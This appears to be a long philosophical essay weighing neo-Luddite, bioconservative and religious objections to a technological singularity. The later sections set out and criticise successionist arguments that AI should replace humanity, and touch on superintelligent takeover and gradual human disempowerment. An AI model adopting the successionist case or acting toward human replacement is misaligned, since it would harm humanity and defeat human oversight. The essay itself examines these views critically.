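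Ellul was less suspicious of forecasts than he should have been. In 1960 the magazine *l'Express* published scientists' predictions for the year 2000: routine trips to the Moon, entirely synthetic food, no disease or famine, a population four times as large, and machines that send knowledge straight into the nervous system. Ellul stressed that the predictions came from serious scientists. Almost none of them came true, and the population only doubled.

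Lewis Mumford, an American historian of cities and technology, counted people as parts of machines. In *The Myth of the Machine* (1967–70), he argued that the first great machine was the army of ranked and supervised workers who built the pyramids. In a 1964 essay, he explained that people put up with such systems because of a "magnificent bribe", in which they can have every material comfort as long as they ask for nothing the system doesn't supply. A singularity would be a larger bribe of this kind than any before it.

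Langdon Winner, an American political scientist, pointed out in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that complex technologies work only if people rebuild their surroundings to suit them. A car is useless without roads, fuel stations and traffic laws. People then adjust their aims to the means they have, which he called "reverse adaptation". In a later essay he described how researchers at the University of California developed a machine to harvest tomatoes and bred tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could survive it. The machine was economical only on large farms. Nobody had set out to ruin small farmers, but the number of growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs had gone by the end of the 1970s.

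Ellul's version is too strong. Sale's survey lists several technologies that protesters helped to stop, including supersonic airliners in the United States and dams in the Grand Canyon. And if nobody can check technology, urging people to refuse a singularity is pointless. Winner's version avoids these objections because it claims only that each adjustment makes sense to the person making it and that adjustments are hard to undo. Competition makes them even harder to undo, as Vinge thought.

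Many neo-Luddites go further and say that technology would cause problems even with good owners. Jerry Mander, a former advertising executive, argued that a nuclear power station run by saints would still be large, dangerous and centralised. He has a point about reactors, which need guards and a grid, while a village can own a windmill. But many technologies are more flexible, such as computers, which people have used both to watch dissidents and to organise them.

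### Illich's threshold

Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest who ran a research centre in Mexico, proposed a way to tell good technology from bad. He thought a useful tool begins to defeat its own purpose once it grows beyond a certain scale.

Illich's main example in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) was medicine. He dated its first "watershed" to about 1913, when a patient with a standard disease began to have a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a medical graduate. He acknowledged the benefits of clean water, quinine, insulin and soap. But he thought medicine passed a second watershed in the mid-1950s, after which doctors bred resistant microbes, prolonged dying and taught people to depend on medical care, so that more medicine meant more suffering. He wanted "convivial" tools, which people control and use for their own purposes.

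Illich (1973) applied the same reasoning to cars in *Energy and Equity*. He calculated that the typical American man spent more than 1,600 hours a year driving his car, parking it and earning the money to pay for it, and travelled 7,500 miles. That is about 4.7 miles an hour, not much faster than walking.

The figure looks too high. At an average of 25 miles an hour, the driving takes 300 hours. Allowing another 300 for parking and waiting leaves 1,000 hours of work to pay for the car. American workers earned about $4 an hour in 1973, so this man would be spending $4,000 a year on his car, roughly the price of a new one. According to an introductory note to an online copy of *Social ideology of the motorcar* (2002), rising wages and cheaper cars had since made drivers somewhat faster, though probably still slower than cyclists.

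The method is better than the number. If a car averages *v* miles an hour on the road and costs *c* dollars a mile, and its owner earns *w* dollars an hour, then

effective speed = 1 ÷ (1/*v* + *c*/*w*)

A new car in the United States now costs about 80 cents a mile to own and run.

| Owner's hourly wage | Car averages 30 mph | Car averages 60 mph | Car is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 8.8 mph | 10.3 mph | 12.5 mph |
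| $35 | 17.8 mph | 25.3 mph | 43.8 mph |

The better-paid driver easily beats a bicycle, but the worse-paid one doesn't. Doubling the car's speed hardly helps the worse-paid driver, who spends most of the time earning the money to pay for the car. A cheap second-hand car would help. The comparison supports Illich's claim that speed benefits people unequally, but it doesn't show that cars waste everyone's time.

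Illich also argued, independently of that calculation, that once most people drive, shops, schools and clinics move further apart, and someone who would rather walk no longer can. He called this a "radical monopoly". In many suburbs, people can choose a carmaker other than Ford, but walking isn't a practical alternative to driving.

### Does the reasoning extend to technology as a whole?

Medicine, Illich's main example, counts against him. American life expectancy has risen by about nine years since 1955, and infant mortality has fallen by about four-fifths. Resistant microbes and overtreatment are real problems. Americans also now spend about 18% of national income on health care, up from 5% in 1960, yet die younger than people in countries that spend much less. These are signs of diminishing returns and waste, but medicine as a whole hasn't become harmful.

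Even if every tool had a threshold, technology in general might not, because people can replace a tool when it stops helping. Kurzweil relies on this kind of replacement when he argues that each method of computing levels off and another takes over.

The time argument would also fail in a fully automated economy. Drivers lose hours because they have to work to pay for their cars, but machines that built, powered and repaired one another could serve people who did no paid work. Illich would still have objected to people's dependence on the machines. He noted that prisoners in rich countries often have more goods and services than their families do, but no say in how those things are made or what to do with them. Someone who lived comfortably on a superintelligence's output could be in the same position. Illich also thought that even abundant, clean energy would act on society like a drug that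 does no physical harm but enslaves its users.

Illich's most relevant limit is on the speed of change. He listed, among the ways to destroy a society, change so fast that laws, customs and political precedents no longer guide anyone's behaviour. A singularity exceeds that limit by definition. Suppose a legislature takes three years to pass a law on a technology. If the technology's power doubles every three years, it will be twice as strong by the time the law passes, but if it doubles every three months, it will be 4,096 times as strong. The European Union's AI law ran into a similar problem. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before they could pass it in 2024. AI could help to draft laws faster, but people would still need time to argue about them and live with the results.

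### The bet on collapse

In 1995 Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of Wired, interviewed Sale and pressed him to say when industrial civilisation would collapse. Sale had never thought about it and, by his account in CounterPunch, "blurted out" 2020, which sounded familiar and far away. Kelly produced a cheque for $1,000 and bet that in 2020 the world would not be "even close" to the convergence of three disasters that Sale described. Sale matched the bet with about all the money in his bank account.

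William Patrick, who had edited books by both men, held the cheques and decided the bet on 31 December 2020. Kelly (2021) published his decision in full in *Concluding our 25-year Bet*.

| Disaster | What Sale had forecast | Patrick's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Economic collapse | a worthless dollar, yen and mark, and a depression many times worse than that of 1930 | Kelly, clearly: currencies were sound and the Dow Jones index had reached 30,000 |
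| War between rich and poor | the poorest fifth in revolt within countries, and poor nations rising against rich ones | a toss-up, with an edge to Sale |
| Environmental disaster | Australia unliveable because of the ozone hole, and much of Africa because of new diseases | Sale: fires, floods, melting ice and record heat were at least "close to" disaster |

Since all three disasters had to happen together, Kelly won, though Patrick called it "a squeaker".

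Patrick was generous to Sale. Australia had terrible fires, but about 25 million people still lived there. On the prediction of revolt, Kelly pointed out that most of the world's poor had become less poor. The ozone hole has begun to heal because governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that caused it, so Sale's forecast was wrong partly because people gave up a harmful technology, as neo-Luddites recommend.

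One bet can't settle whether industrial society is worth the harm it does, but it is evidence that the society is more resilient than Sale believed. Kelly thought Sale had judged the problems correctly but underrated people's ability to solve them, as when scientists produced Covid-19 vaccines within a year. But people need time to respond, and the world changed much more slowly from 1995 to 2020 than it would during a singularity.

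Predictions of collapse are also a poor reason to oppose a singularity, because a singularity couldn't happen if industrial civilisation were about to fall. Kelly offered Sale a second bet, double or nothing, on 2045, the year Kurzweil predicts for the singularity, but Sale didn't accept.

### Neo-Luddism now

The best-known neo-Luddite today is the English writer Paul Kingsnorth, a former environmental campaigner and convert to Orthodox Christianity. His bestseller *Against the Machine* (2025) draws on Ellul, the farmer and poet Wendell Berry and the French mystic Simone Weil. According to *The arrogance of the tech-skeptics* (Dee, 2026), Kingsnorth believes that technology and capitalism together have caused a spiritual crisis. He wants people to hold on to their past, community, place and prayer.

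Kingsnorth's earlier essay *Dark Ecology* borrows Ronald Wright's idea of a "progress trap", an improvement that later turns out to be a step backwards. Stone Age hunters became so good at killing large animals that they ran out of them. In the twentieth century, new crops and chemicals fed perhaps a billion people, but the chemicals killed wildlife and the crops exhausted soils, so scientists now offer genetically modified crops as the remedy. By this reasoning, Schmidt's plan to let AI solve the climate problem is the next trap. The pattern is real, but a trap can still leave people better off, as the new crops did for those who might otherwise have starved.

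Kingsnorth thinks it is far too late to dismantle the machine. He advises readers to withdraw, protect wild places, build refuges and learn practical skills, such as mowing with a scythe, which he teaches. He says none of this will save the world. His refusal is therefore mostly personal and would do little to stop a company from building a superintelligence.

Other people who call themselves Luddites care more about work than about wilderness. A Working Library quotes a Brookings article that defines the modern Luddite as someone who rejects the idea that technology is inevitable and wants it to "serve the many, not the few". Hollywood's screenwriters followed this approach in 2023, when they won a contract after a 148-day strike. Under the contract, studios can't make writers use AI, but writers may use it if the studio agrees.

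These Luddites want control over technology, so they might accept a singularity whose benefits everyone shared. But an example in Sale's survey suggests that this would be risky. When shipping containers arrived, the American dockers' union let companies automate in return for wages guaranteed for life. The workforce shrank by 90%, the union lost its power, and its leaders later admitted the deal had been a mistake. People who gave up their jobs for a share of AI's profits would be making a similar deal, and could not threaten to strike if the payments stopped.

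### Medicine, food and brain implants

The most obvious objection to neo-Luddism is that technology keeps people alive. Before modern medicine and sanitation, nearly half of all children died before adulthood. Today fewer than one in twenty die before their fifth birthday. Dee points out that smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination ended it, and asks whether the vaccine was a spiritual catastrophe. Roszak took this objection seriously. Surgery had saved his life, medicine had later saved his wife's, and he expected to stop breathing without his asthma drugs. He described himself as "conflicted" and thought it wise to stay that way.

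Dismantling industry would kill even more people. Roughly half of the world's people rely for food on synthetic fertiliser, which depends on large chemical plants. Illich admitted that a change to convivial tools would seriously threaten many people's survival, and hoped the change would not happen all at once. No version of neo-Luddism that abolishes industry quickly is defensible.

But opposing a singularity doesn't require anyone to abolish industry. A country could keep its vaccines, water treatment plants and fertiliser and still decline to build a superintelligence. It would give up any further cures the superintelligence might have found, which is a serious loss, though very different from losing the cures it already has.

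Dee also complains that Kingsnorth's way of thinking is so crude that it leaves no way to distinguish a cochlear implant, which lets deaf people hear, from a Neuralink brain chip. She is right that if all technology belongs to one machine, there is no reason to accept one device and reject the other. But the two devices are more alike than she suggests. The first person to receive a Neuralink chip, in 2024, was a paralysed man who uses it to control a computer. In 1991 the American National Association of the Deaf condemned the approval of cochlear implants for children, partly to defend a community with its own language. It softened its position in 2000.

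Illich and Glendinning offer better ways to judge an implant. Illich would ask whether its user controls it, and Glendinning would ask who else it would harm. More than 350 people had received artificial retinas from the American company Second Sight when it stopped supporting the devices around 2020, and some went blind again when theirs failed. A brain implant that people needed to keep a job would raise the same worry about control for far more people, and it would also be a radical monopoly.

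Critics in rich countries also risk telling poorer ones to do without things the critics enjoy. In *Where have all the Luddites gone?*, Barbour (2023) reports that the writer Richard King concedes this must be infuriating, but argues that the rich world should serve as a warning, not a model. Some people in poor countries, such as the coal loaders of Piparwar, object to modern technology themselves, though many others want more electricity and better hospitals.

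King also argues that few scholars now criticise technology as a whole because they distrust any fixed account of human nature, as academics have for half a century. To say that machines corrupt people, a critic needs some idea of what people would be without them. King wants to revive the idea of a fixed human nature. He accepts that making tools is part of that nature, but tries to separate tools that harness the natural world, such as windmills, from those that alter its fabric, such as nuclear reactors and genetic engineering. He admits that the distinction is hard to make.

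## Would remaking human beings cost them dignity or freedom?

King thinks critics of technology need an account of human nature. *What is Bioconservatism?* (Suuronen, 2024) divides bioconservatives into those who try to provide one and those who try to argue without one. The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama defends a fixed human nature. The philosophers Hannah Arendt and Jürgen Habermas thought people have no fixed essence, and defended the conditions that let them act freely and treat one another as equals.

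Neither Arendt nor Habermas was a conservative in the ordinary sense. Habermas spent his career on the German left, but said in 2011 that he would "happily" be called bioconservative.

### Arendt on limits

Arendt published *The Human Condition* in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. She thought that leaving the Earth and creating life in a test tube both expressed a wish to exchange the life people have been given for one they have made themselves. She most wanted to protect "natality", the human capacity to begin something new.

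In her notebooks, Arendt divided the history of technology into four stages. People first made things from natural materials, then harnessed wind and water, and then imitated natural forces with engines. In the nuclear age, they began to let loose processes they could no longer control.

Arendt thought automation could free people from toil, and Suuronen stresses that she was no technophobe. But she wanted people to accept the Earth as their home and mortality as a basic condition of what they do. She called the idea of progress in mankind itself, rather than in the world people live in, "an idiotic notion", and asked who would decide what counted as progress. She also feared that if people became immortal, everything thinkers had written in the face of death would look ridiculous, like a corrected mistake. This seems exaggerated, because people who have never feared the plague still read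 Boccaccio. Her fear of runaway processes is harder to dismiss, because an intelligence explosion would be such a process.

### Fukuyama: equal rights need a shared nature

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Fukuyama defined human nature as the behaviour and characteristics that are typical of the species and come from genes, not the environment. He used "Factor X" to mean the essential human quality that remains when we disregard someone's skin colour, class, sex and talents. He didn't think it could be reduced to a single ability, such as reason or language.

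1. All human beings have equal rights because they share Factor X, which gives them a higher moral status than the rest of nature.
2. Factor X depends on their common genetic nature.
3. Biotechnology could change that nature, perhaps in some people and not others, and perhaps without anyone noticing the loss.
4. Equal rights would then have no basis.

He concluded that governments should restrict technologies that alter human nature.

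The best-known reply is Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). He distinguishes dignity as moral status, the right to basic respect, from dignity as excellence, and argues that posthumans could have both. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to non-white people, and nobody else had to lose it. Bostrom sees no reason why they couldn't extend it to posthumans too. He also doubts that enhanced people would form a separate species and attack everyone else. The tallest nine-tenths of the population could already attack the shortest tenth, but laws and institutions prevent this.

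In a later essay, Bostrom drew on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's account of dignity as a quality. According to The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom*, Bostrom ignored Kolnai's warnings against the kind of posthuman world Bostrom imagined.

The American philosopher Allen Buchanan attacked the appeal to human nature in 2009. Human nature contains bad traits as well as good ones, he argued, and people can tell them apart only by a standard of good that doesn't come from human nature. He also argued that moral status is best understood as a threshold. An 80-year-old has no more votes than an 18-year-old, and on this view a brilliant posthuman would likewise have no more basic rights than an ordinary person.

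Buchanan's threshold argument is a good reply to Fukuyama for healthy adults. It is weaker for newborn babies and people with severe dementia, who may fall below any threshold of ability but would all be covered by a right based on belonging to the species.

Bostrom's historical examples suggest that we could learn to respect posthumans, but they are less reassuring about whether posthumans would respect us, which worried Fukuyama at least as much. In each example, people with power granted full moral status to people without it, often under pressure from those whose work or obedience they needed, but posthumans might not need us for anything.

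### Habermas: who is the author of a life?

In *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas (2003) begins with the view that philosophers in a diverse society should work out what is just and leave people to choose their own way of life. He then asks whether philosophers can stay neutral about genetic technology, which may affect people's ability to see their lives as their own.

1. To take part in moral life as an equal, a person must be able to see herself as the sole author of her life, and see others in the same way.
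2. She can do so partly because nobody chose her genes.
3. If her parents designed her, they built their own preferences into her. She can argue with their advice, but she can't argue with her genes.
4. She may therefore feel unable to take full responsibility for her life, and she and her designers can never be on an equal footing.

He concludes that parents should alter a child's genes only to prevent serious disease, where they can presume the child would consent. *Medicine as Culture Illness* (2025) quotes his fear that a "programmed person" might lack the mental precondition for taking "sole responsibility for her own life". He doesn't claim that nature is sacred or that genetic engineering crosses a natural boundary.

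Bostrom answers that a designed child would have as much choice as one whose genes came about by chance, and perhaps more, since health and intelligence open more paths than they close. This is true, but it doesn't quite meet Habermas's objection, which concerns the child's relationship with whoever chose the genes. Someone who trips over another person's foot may fall just as they would over a tree root, but they have someone to resent for it.

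A better reply is that the third premise draws too sharp a line between genes and upbringing. Parents also choose a child's first language, diet and early schooling. Adults can't undo these choices, yet most still regard their lives as their own.

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) offers some evidence of how children might react to learning that their parents chose their traits. Bostrom recalls that people in the 1970s predicted severe psychological damage to children who learned they had been conceived in a laboratory. More than ten million children have now been born through IVF, and studies have generally found them as well adjusted as others. But most of their parents used IVF to have a child rather than to choose its traits. A closer test began in 2025, when the American company Nucleus Genomics started selling predictions of embryos' future height and intelligence to parents using IVF. The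 first children selected with these predictions will be adults in the 2040s.

Habermas claimed only that "we cannot rule out" the harm. Bostrom points out that nobody would ban playing Mozart to pregnant women for fear that a musical child might one day feel programmed. He suspects that bias explains why people judge genetic changes differently, and he later helped devise a "reversal test" to detect such bias.

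*Ruptured formalism*, a review in Radical Philosophy, also objects that the argument forces Habermas to give up his neutrality about how people should live. He could reply that neutrality is worth having only if people can make choices they recognise as their own.

### Sandel: the drive to mastery

In *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) rejects the argument that designing children genetically violates their autonomy. He writes that no child chooses its own genes, and that the alternative to a designing parent is a genetic lottery. He adds that the argument cannot explain why people feel uneasy about adults who enhance themselves. He objects instead to the wish to master everything, including "the mystery of birth".

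1. People's talents are largely unchosen, and in that sense gifts.
2. Awareness of this keeps parents humble, limits what anyone can be blamed for, and gives talented people a reason to share with those who have been less lucky.
3. If genetic enhancement became routine, people would come to see talents as choices.

Sandel concludes that enhancement would weaken humility and solidarity and place a crushing responsibility on everyone, even if it were safe, voluntary and available to all. He writes that a coach who can now blame a basketball player for standing in the wrong place may in future blame him for being too short. Sandel does not object to curing disease, because he thinks a cure lets a child's natural abilities flourish.

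His example of solidarity is insurance. Suppose ten people in a hundred will develop an illness that costs $50,000 to treat. If nobody knows which ten, all hundred will agree to pay $5,000 each. If a genetic test identifies them, the other ninety will leave, and the ten will have to pay $50,000 each.

Sandel believes that people can recognise talents as gifts without believing in a giver, according to Commonweal's review of his later book. There is also evidence that luck makes people more willing to share. In an experiment published in 2020, Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden asked Americans and Norwegians to divide money between pairs of workers. In both countries, people accepted much more inequality when one worker had performed better than when one had been lucky.

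Buchanan argued that people can want to improve something without wanting to master everything. Someone who takes a pill to improve their memory may not want to control the rest of life. A textbook edition of *The Case against Perfection* quotes two more critics. The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock thinks opponents of enhancement really object to a style of parenting, and that it would be better to ask which kinds of parenting help children to flourish. The journalist William Saletan recalls that people once thought having a coach was unsporting, and expects the case against genetic engineering to seem just as quaint. Sandel partly agrees with Steinbock. He says pushy parents who hire tutors and sports coaches show the same drive to mastery, but he takes this as a reason to criticise them, not to excuse enhancement.

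The argument about solidarity has another weakness. A girl whose parents paid for her talents did nothing to earn them. She was lucky to have parents who could afford them, so she has as much reason to share as someone who was lucky in the genetic lottery. Solidarity also doesn't have to depend on ignorance. Most rich countries make healthy people help pay for treating sick ones, and would still do so if everyone knew their own risks.

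### Kass: the uses of mortality

Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist who chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council, opposes the conquest of ageing. He named his 2001 essay on the subject, First Things' *L’Chaim and Its Limits*, after the Jewish toast "to life". It argues:

1. Four goods depend on knowing that we will die: interest in life, serious purpose, the love of beauty and of one another, and moral nobility.
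2. People who didn't have to die would lose most of these goods.
3. People who long for immortality really want wholeness, wisdom or God, and extra years on Earth can't provide them.

Kass concludes that immortals would be worse off than we are, and so unlike us that choosing immortality would mean choosing to become "someone else". He asks whether professional tennis players with longer lives would really enjoy playing 25% more games. He says Homer's immortal gods lead frivolous lives, while Odysseus turns down a goddess's offer of immortality to go home to his ageing wife. Kass also thinks people who want to live for ever are in principle hostile to children, because children exist to take their place.

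He allows for exceptions, saying that the desire to understand things does not depend on a deadline and that the best friendships might keep growing. These exceptions matter because Kurzweil also hopes to spend a longer life learning.

The most serious difficulty is that saving a life and extending it are hard to tell apart. Kass says there is no virtue in an early death and that doctors should treat disease. But the main diseases that kill old people are largely caused by ageing. Curing every cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy, because many of the people it saved would soon die of something else. A drug that slowed ageing would delay cancer, heart disease and dementia, and it is hard to see why doctors who should treat each of these diseases should refuse to use it.

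Kass asks whether ten extra healthy years would be unreasonable, then fifteen, then twenty, and admits that he knows of no principle for deciding where to stop. This makes a legal limit hard to justify. It doesn't refute him, because a life of ten thousand years could still differ greatly from one of ninety even if nobody can say where the difference begins.

Ending ageing wouldn't make anyone immortal. About one in a thousand Americans in their twenties dies each year, mostly from accidents, drugs and violence. If that risk never rose with age, people would live for about another thousand years on average, and half would die within 700. They could still risk their lives for one another, and would have more to lose. They would still know they were going to die, though death would probably seem too distant to hurry them.

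In *Indefinite Longevity (or the Dilemma of Vampires)*, published in First Things, a conservative critic agrees with Kass that people now come to terms with death through a gradual decline they can't avoid. But he argues that nobody could accept death this way once it became avoidable. People who took Kass's advice would have to choose to die, which is much harder than accepting that death is inevitable.

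### Kass: the wisdom of repugnance

Kass's other well-known argument is against cloning human beings. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) writes that "revulsion is not an argument", but he thinks that in crucial cases it expresses wisdom people can't fully put into words. His examples include incest between consenting adults and eating human flesh. Hardly anyone could fully explain why these are wrong, and we would distrust someone who therefore felt free to do them. Most people feel a similar horror at cloning. Kass infers that cloning is probably wrong too, and that its defenders must show that the horror is mere timidity or superstition.

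But people have felt the same horror at things that turned out to be harmless. In 1958 only 4% of Americans told Gallup they approved of marriage between black and white people, and in 2021 94% did. Konner (2007) recalls in *Our Bodies, Our Choices* that medieval clerics warned that seeking medical treatment showed a lack of faith. Kass himself opposed IVF in the early 1970s.

In a 2009 reply, the philosophers Rebecca Roache and Steve Clarke accept that intuitions are often reliable, but argue that known biases distort many intuitions about enhancement. They ask bioconservatives to look for the reasons behind their feelings, not to ignore them. They argue that people who don't share an unexplained feeling have no cause to act on it, and that bioconservatives who won't give reasons will lose influence over policy.

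This seems right, and Kass partly meets the request. He argues that cloning would burden a child with the identity of someone who had already lived, and would turn having children into a kind of manufacture. People can discuss these reasons, and once he has given them, the revulsion adds little to his argument.

### From genes to machines

These writers focused mainly on genes and drugs, although Kass also mentioned computer implants in the brain. Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines, while others expect unaltered people to live beside a superintelligence. The arguments about dignity and freedom are not equally strong in both cases.

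Taken literally, Fukuyama's definition of human nature doesn't apply to brain implants, because they don't change genes. But implants make his worry about equality more serious. Bostrom's reply assumes that enhanced and ordinary people would overlap in ability, as tall and short people do in strength. Human genes vary within fairly narrow limits, but computers keep improving. If computing kept getting cheaper at the rate Kurzweil reports, an implant would have only a thirteenth of the computing power of one bought for the same price five years later. Thinking might not improve in proportion, but there would be no guarantee that people's abilities would overlap.

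Bostrom partly anticipated this. He wrote in 2005 that anyone creating a being able to take over the planet should have to ensure that it had humane inclinations, and that the programmer of a superintelligence should have to make a strong case that launching it was safer than not launching it. His defence of the freedom to enhance oneself is therefore far from a defence of pursuing a singularity.

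Fukuyama gives humans a higher status than other animals because they have some special quality. If that quality turned out to be an ability that comes in degrees, such as intelligence, a superintelligence could claim a higher status than humans by the same argument. Buchanan's threshold would protect ordinary people better.

Habermas has no obvious objection to an adult who chooses an implant, because nobody else has designed her. But an implant runs on software, and the company that updates it could keep changing how she thinks, whereas parents can choose a child's genes only once. If AI systems ever became persons, Habermas's argument would apply to them even more directly, since companies deliberately shape their characters through training.

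Sandel's fear about responsibility applies easily to implants, since an employer could blame a slow worker for not having one. His fear about solidarity might not apply to people who lived beside a superintelligence that did all the work. Nobody's talents would earn much, and people who lived well would do so mainly because they owned machines or could vote for a share of the output. They would find it hard to believe that they had earned their comfort.

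Kass's argument about mortality applies best to a mind that runs on a computer and has backup copies. Accidents would no longer limit its life. It could also hardly sacrifice itself for anyone if another copy could carry on, so the nobility that Kass values would be at stake.

Kass also predicted that once technology had conquered human nature, "Promethean man will become a contented cow", and he cited Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Bostrom points out that Huxley's rulers deliberately stunt most of their subjects, which is the opposite of enhancement. But Kass's phrase could also describe people whom a superintelligence kept comfortable without changing their genes.

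Arendt's argument carries over best because it doesn't depend on any change to the human body. If machines took over government and the economy, people could keep their genes, their mortality and their equality with one another, and still lose the power to begin anything that mattered in public life. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. Superintelligence alone would not cause it, since people might keep making important decisions themselves, even if machines would make them better. Whether people could do so while competing with others who let machines decide is a question about politics rather than human nature.

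### What the pope says

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching) about AI. It compares two building projects from the Bible. The builders of Babel wanted to make a name for themselves with a tower that reached heaven, while the people of Jerusalem shared the work of rebuilding their ruined city. Leo says the choice today is between these two ways of building, not between accepting and rejecting technology.

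He describes transhumanism and posthumanism as collections of separate ideas that share common assumptions. Transhumanists, in his account, want to improve human abilities with medicine, devices and algorithms. The more radical posthumanists look forward to merging people, machines and the environment, and even to a new stage of evolution. He objects mainly to the outlook behind these plans. He warns that if people come to see human beings as something to perfect or surpass, they will more easily accept that some lives are less useful or less worthy, and the most vulnerable will suffer for it.

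His other objection is that people often flourish through their limits, including illness, old age and suffering, which he says give rise to compassion, generosity and worship. He agrees that relieving suffering is right, but thinks that eliminating it entirely would also extinguish love and desire. He writes that Christians have their own idea of becoming "more than human", through God's grace rather than technology.

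Some of his claims make sense without belief in God, while others don't.

| Leo's claim | Religious premise | What a secular reader could share |
|---|---|---|
| All people have equal dignity | God made them in his image | Basic rights shouldn't depend on ability or performance |
| Limits help people to mature | Weakness opens them to God | Illness and loss can teach compassion and bring people together |
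| Grace is the true way to become "more than human" | Only God can raise people to share in divine life | Love and moral growth matter more than greater powers |
| Humanity must "never be replaced or surpassed" | Christ reveals its full grandeur | People should not give up their capacity for relationship and love |

The evidence for his warning about vulnerable people is mixed. Denmark began offering all pregnant women screening for Down's syndrome in 2004, and since then more than 95% of those who received a diagnosis have chosen an abortion. This fits his fear that people will come to regard some lives as less desirable. But a society that tries to prevent a condition can also take better care of the people who have it. The average life expectancy of Americans with Down's syndrome rose from about 25 years in the early 1980s to about 60, because doctors became more willing to operate on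 their hearts and families stopped sending them to institutions.

His claim about suffering is partly true. Anyone who loves another person can lose them, so some grief is inseparable from love. But people could love each other just as much without the pain of bone cancer. Like Kass, he gives no rule for deciding which limits people should accept and which they should try to overcome.

Much of what he says about AI itself concerns power. He wants to "disarm" AI, meaning free it from the race for commercial and military dominance, and he supports slower adoption at times. He also says that aligning AI with human values isn't enough if a few companies choose the values. A secular reader could accept all of this. He also asserts, without argument, that AI systems feel neither joy nor pain and don't understand what they produce, which is more disputed.

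The encyclical's strongest statement, that humanity must never be "replaced or surpassed", is narrower than it seems. Leo himself says that AI already often surpasses human intelligence in speed and computation, and he defines the essence of humanity as "the capacity for relationship and love". By that standard, a superintelligence could outthink everyone without surpassing them in what matters most, and a person with a brain implant would remain fully human as long as she could still love. He would object far more to machines replacing people altogether.

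## Is it reasonable to prefer humanity as it is?

Most people would share Leo's objection to being replaced by machines, whether or not they believe in God. A few scientists and philosophers would welcome the replacement, and they regard the wish to keep humanity as a prejudice in favour of whatever we happen to be. Defenders of enhancement make a milder version of the same charge against people who would rather stay as they are.

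### The case for replacement

The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that robots would supplant the human race. He looked forward to it, and thought of the robots as our offspring. He believed that a person is a pattern of activity in the head and body, which a machine could continue, and that "the rest is jelly". He expected these minds to eventually spread outwards from the Sun and turn lifeless matter into thought, much as in Kurzweil's sixth epoch.

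Writers now often call people who share this hope successionists. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who later shared the 2024 Turing Award, argued in a 2023 talk that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. Elon Musk says that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, once called him a "speciesist" for taking humanity's side.

The philosopher Derek Shiller gave the idea a more careful defence in 2017. His argument runs roughly as follows:

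1. If we can give future generations a much better world at a fairly small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do so.
2. We may soon be able to create artificial beings whose lives go much better than human lives.
3. The planet's resources would do more good in their hands than in those of our descendants.

He concludes that we should arrange for our own extinction. This wouldn't require killing anyone, because people could simply stop having children.

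The third premise is the weakest. Happy machines could live away from Earth, so someone who accepts the first two premises has a reason to create them, but little reason to get rid of humanity.

### Rubin's reply

The political scientist Charles Rubin answered Moravec and Kurzweil in "Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature", published in *The New Atlantis* in 2003. He calls them "extinctionists" and objects to their use of the word "we". Rubin argues that they make the future attractive by promising what people want, such as an end to death and frustrated desire, but that people want these things because they have bodies that age and hunger, which the machines would not have. Moravec admits that uploaded minds would have to discard their memories and interests to keep up with competitors, and so "must die bit by bit", which means the immortality he offers would go to somebody else. Rubin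 adds that a lemur dropped into our world would react with fear and confusion, and he expects that we would feel the same in Moravec's.

Rubin also denies that evolution gives us any duty to make way for a successor. He is right, because a theory of which creatures survive implies no duty to die out. His argument about "we" is a good answer to people who expect to live for ever as software, but not to Shiller, whose argument doesn't need the artificial beings to be us. And if we can't understand what would be good for such beings, we can't be sure that their world would be worse than ours. Rubin accepts that the question is open, but a benefit that may not exist doesn't justify giving up a species.

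Both sides in this debate compare becoming posthuman to growing up. Rubin says a person's robot successor might relate to them as an adult does to the baby they once were, whose life the adult can't remember. Bostrom and Ord (2006) draw the opposite lesson in *The Reversal Test*, since growing up changes a child profoundly and nobody thinks it is bad for the child. But the adults who raise a child can vouch for adulthood because they know what it is like, and nobody can do that for posthuman life.

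### Would peaceful extinction be bad?

Nearly everyone agrees that it would be terrible if a superintelligence killed us all, but the philosopher Torres (2025) shows in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that they disagree about why. Torres distinguishes *going extinct*, the process in which the last people die, from *being extinct*, the state in which no people exist. On "equivalence views", extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. On "further-loss views", the absence of humanity is also bad, because it means no more happiness, science, art or moral choice. "Pro-extinctionists" think this absence would be an improvement, because people suffer so much or do so much harm to nature, though most of them oppose killing anyone.

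The word "humanity" also causes confusion. Bostrom has defined it as Earth-originating intelligent life, and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. By these definitions, machines could wipe out our species without causing human extinction. Someone who wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and someone working to replace it can therefore both say that we must avoid extinction.

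If everyone chose to stop having children, the views would lead to these judgements:

| View | Nothing replaces us | Happy machines replace us |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad | Not bad |
| Further loss, where "humanity" means our species | Bad | Bad |
| Further loss, where "humanity" includes machine descendants | Bad | Perhaps no loss |
| Pro-extinction | An improvement | Depends on whether the machines suffer or harm nature |

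Torres mostly holds an equivalence view, which is grounds for condemning a violent takeover but not for objecting to Shiller's plan. A critic of that plan has to name something that would be lost even if nobody suffered. Torres quotes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who thinks that valuing something nearly always involves wanting it to last, and lists songs, jokes, friendships and family celebrations among the things that would end with us. But machines might have their own songs and jokes, so the critic also needs a reason to want ours.

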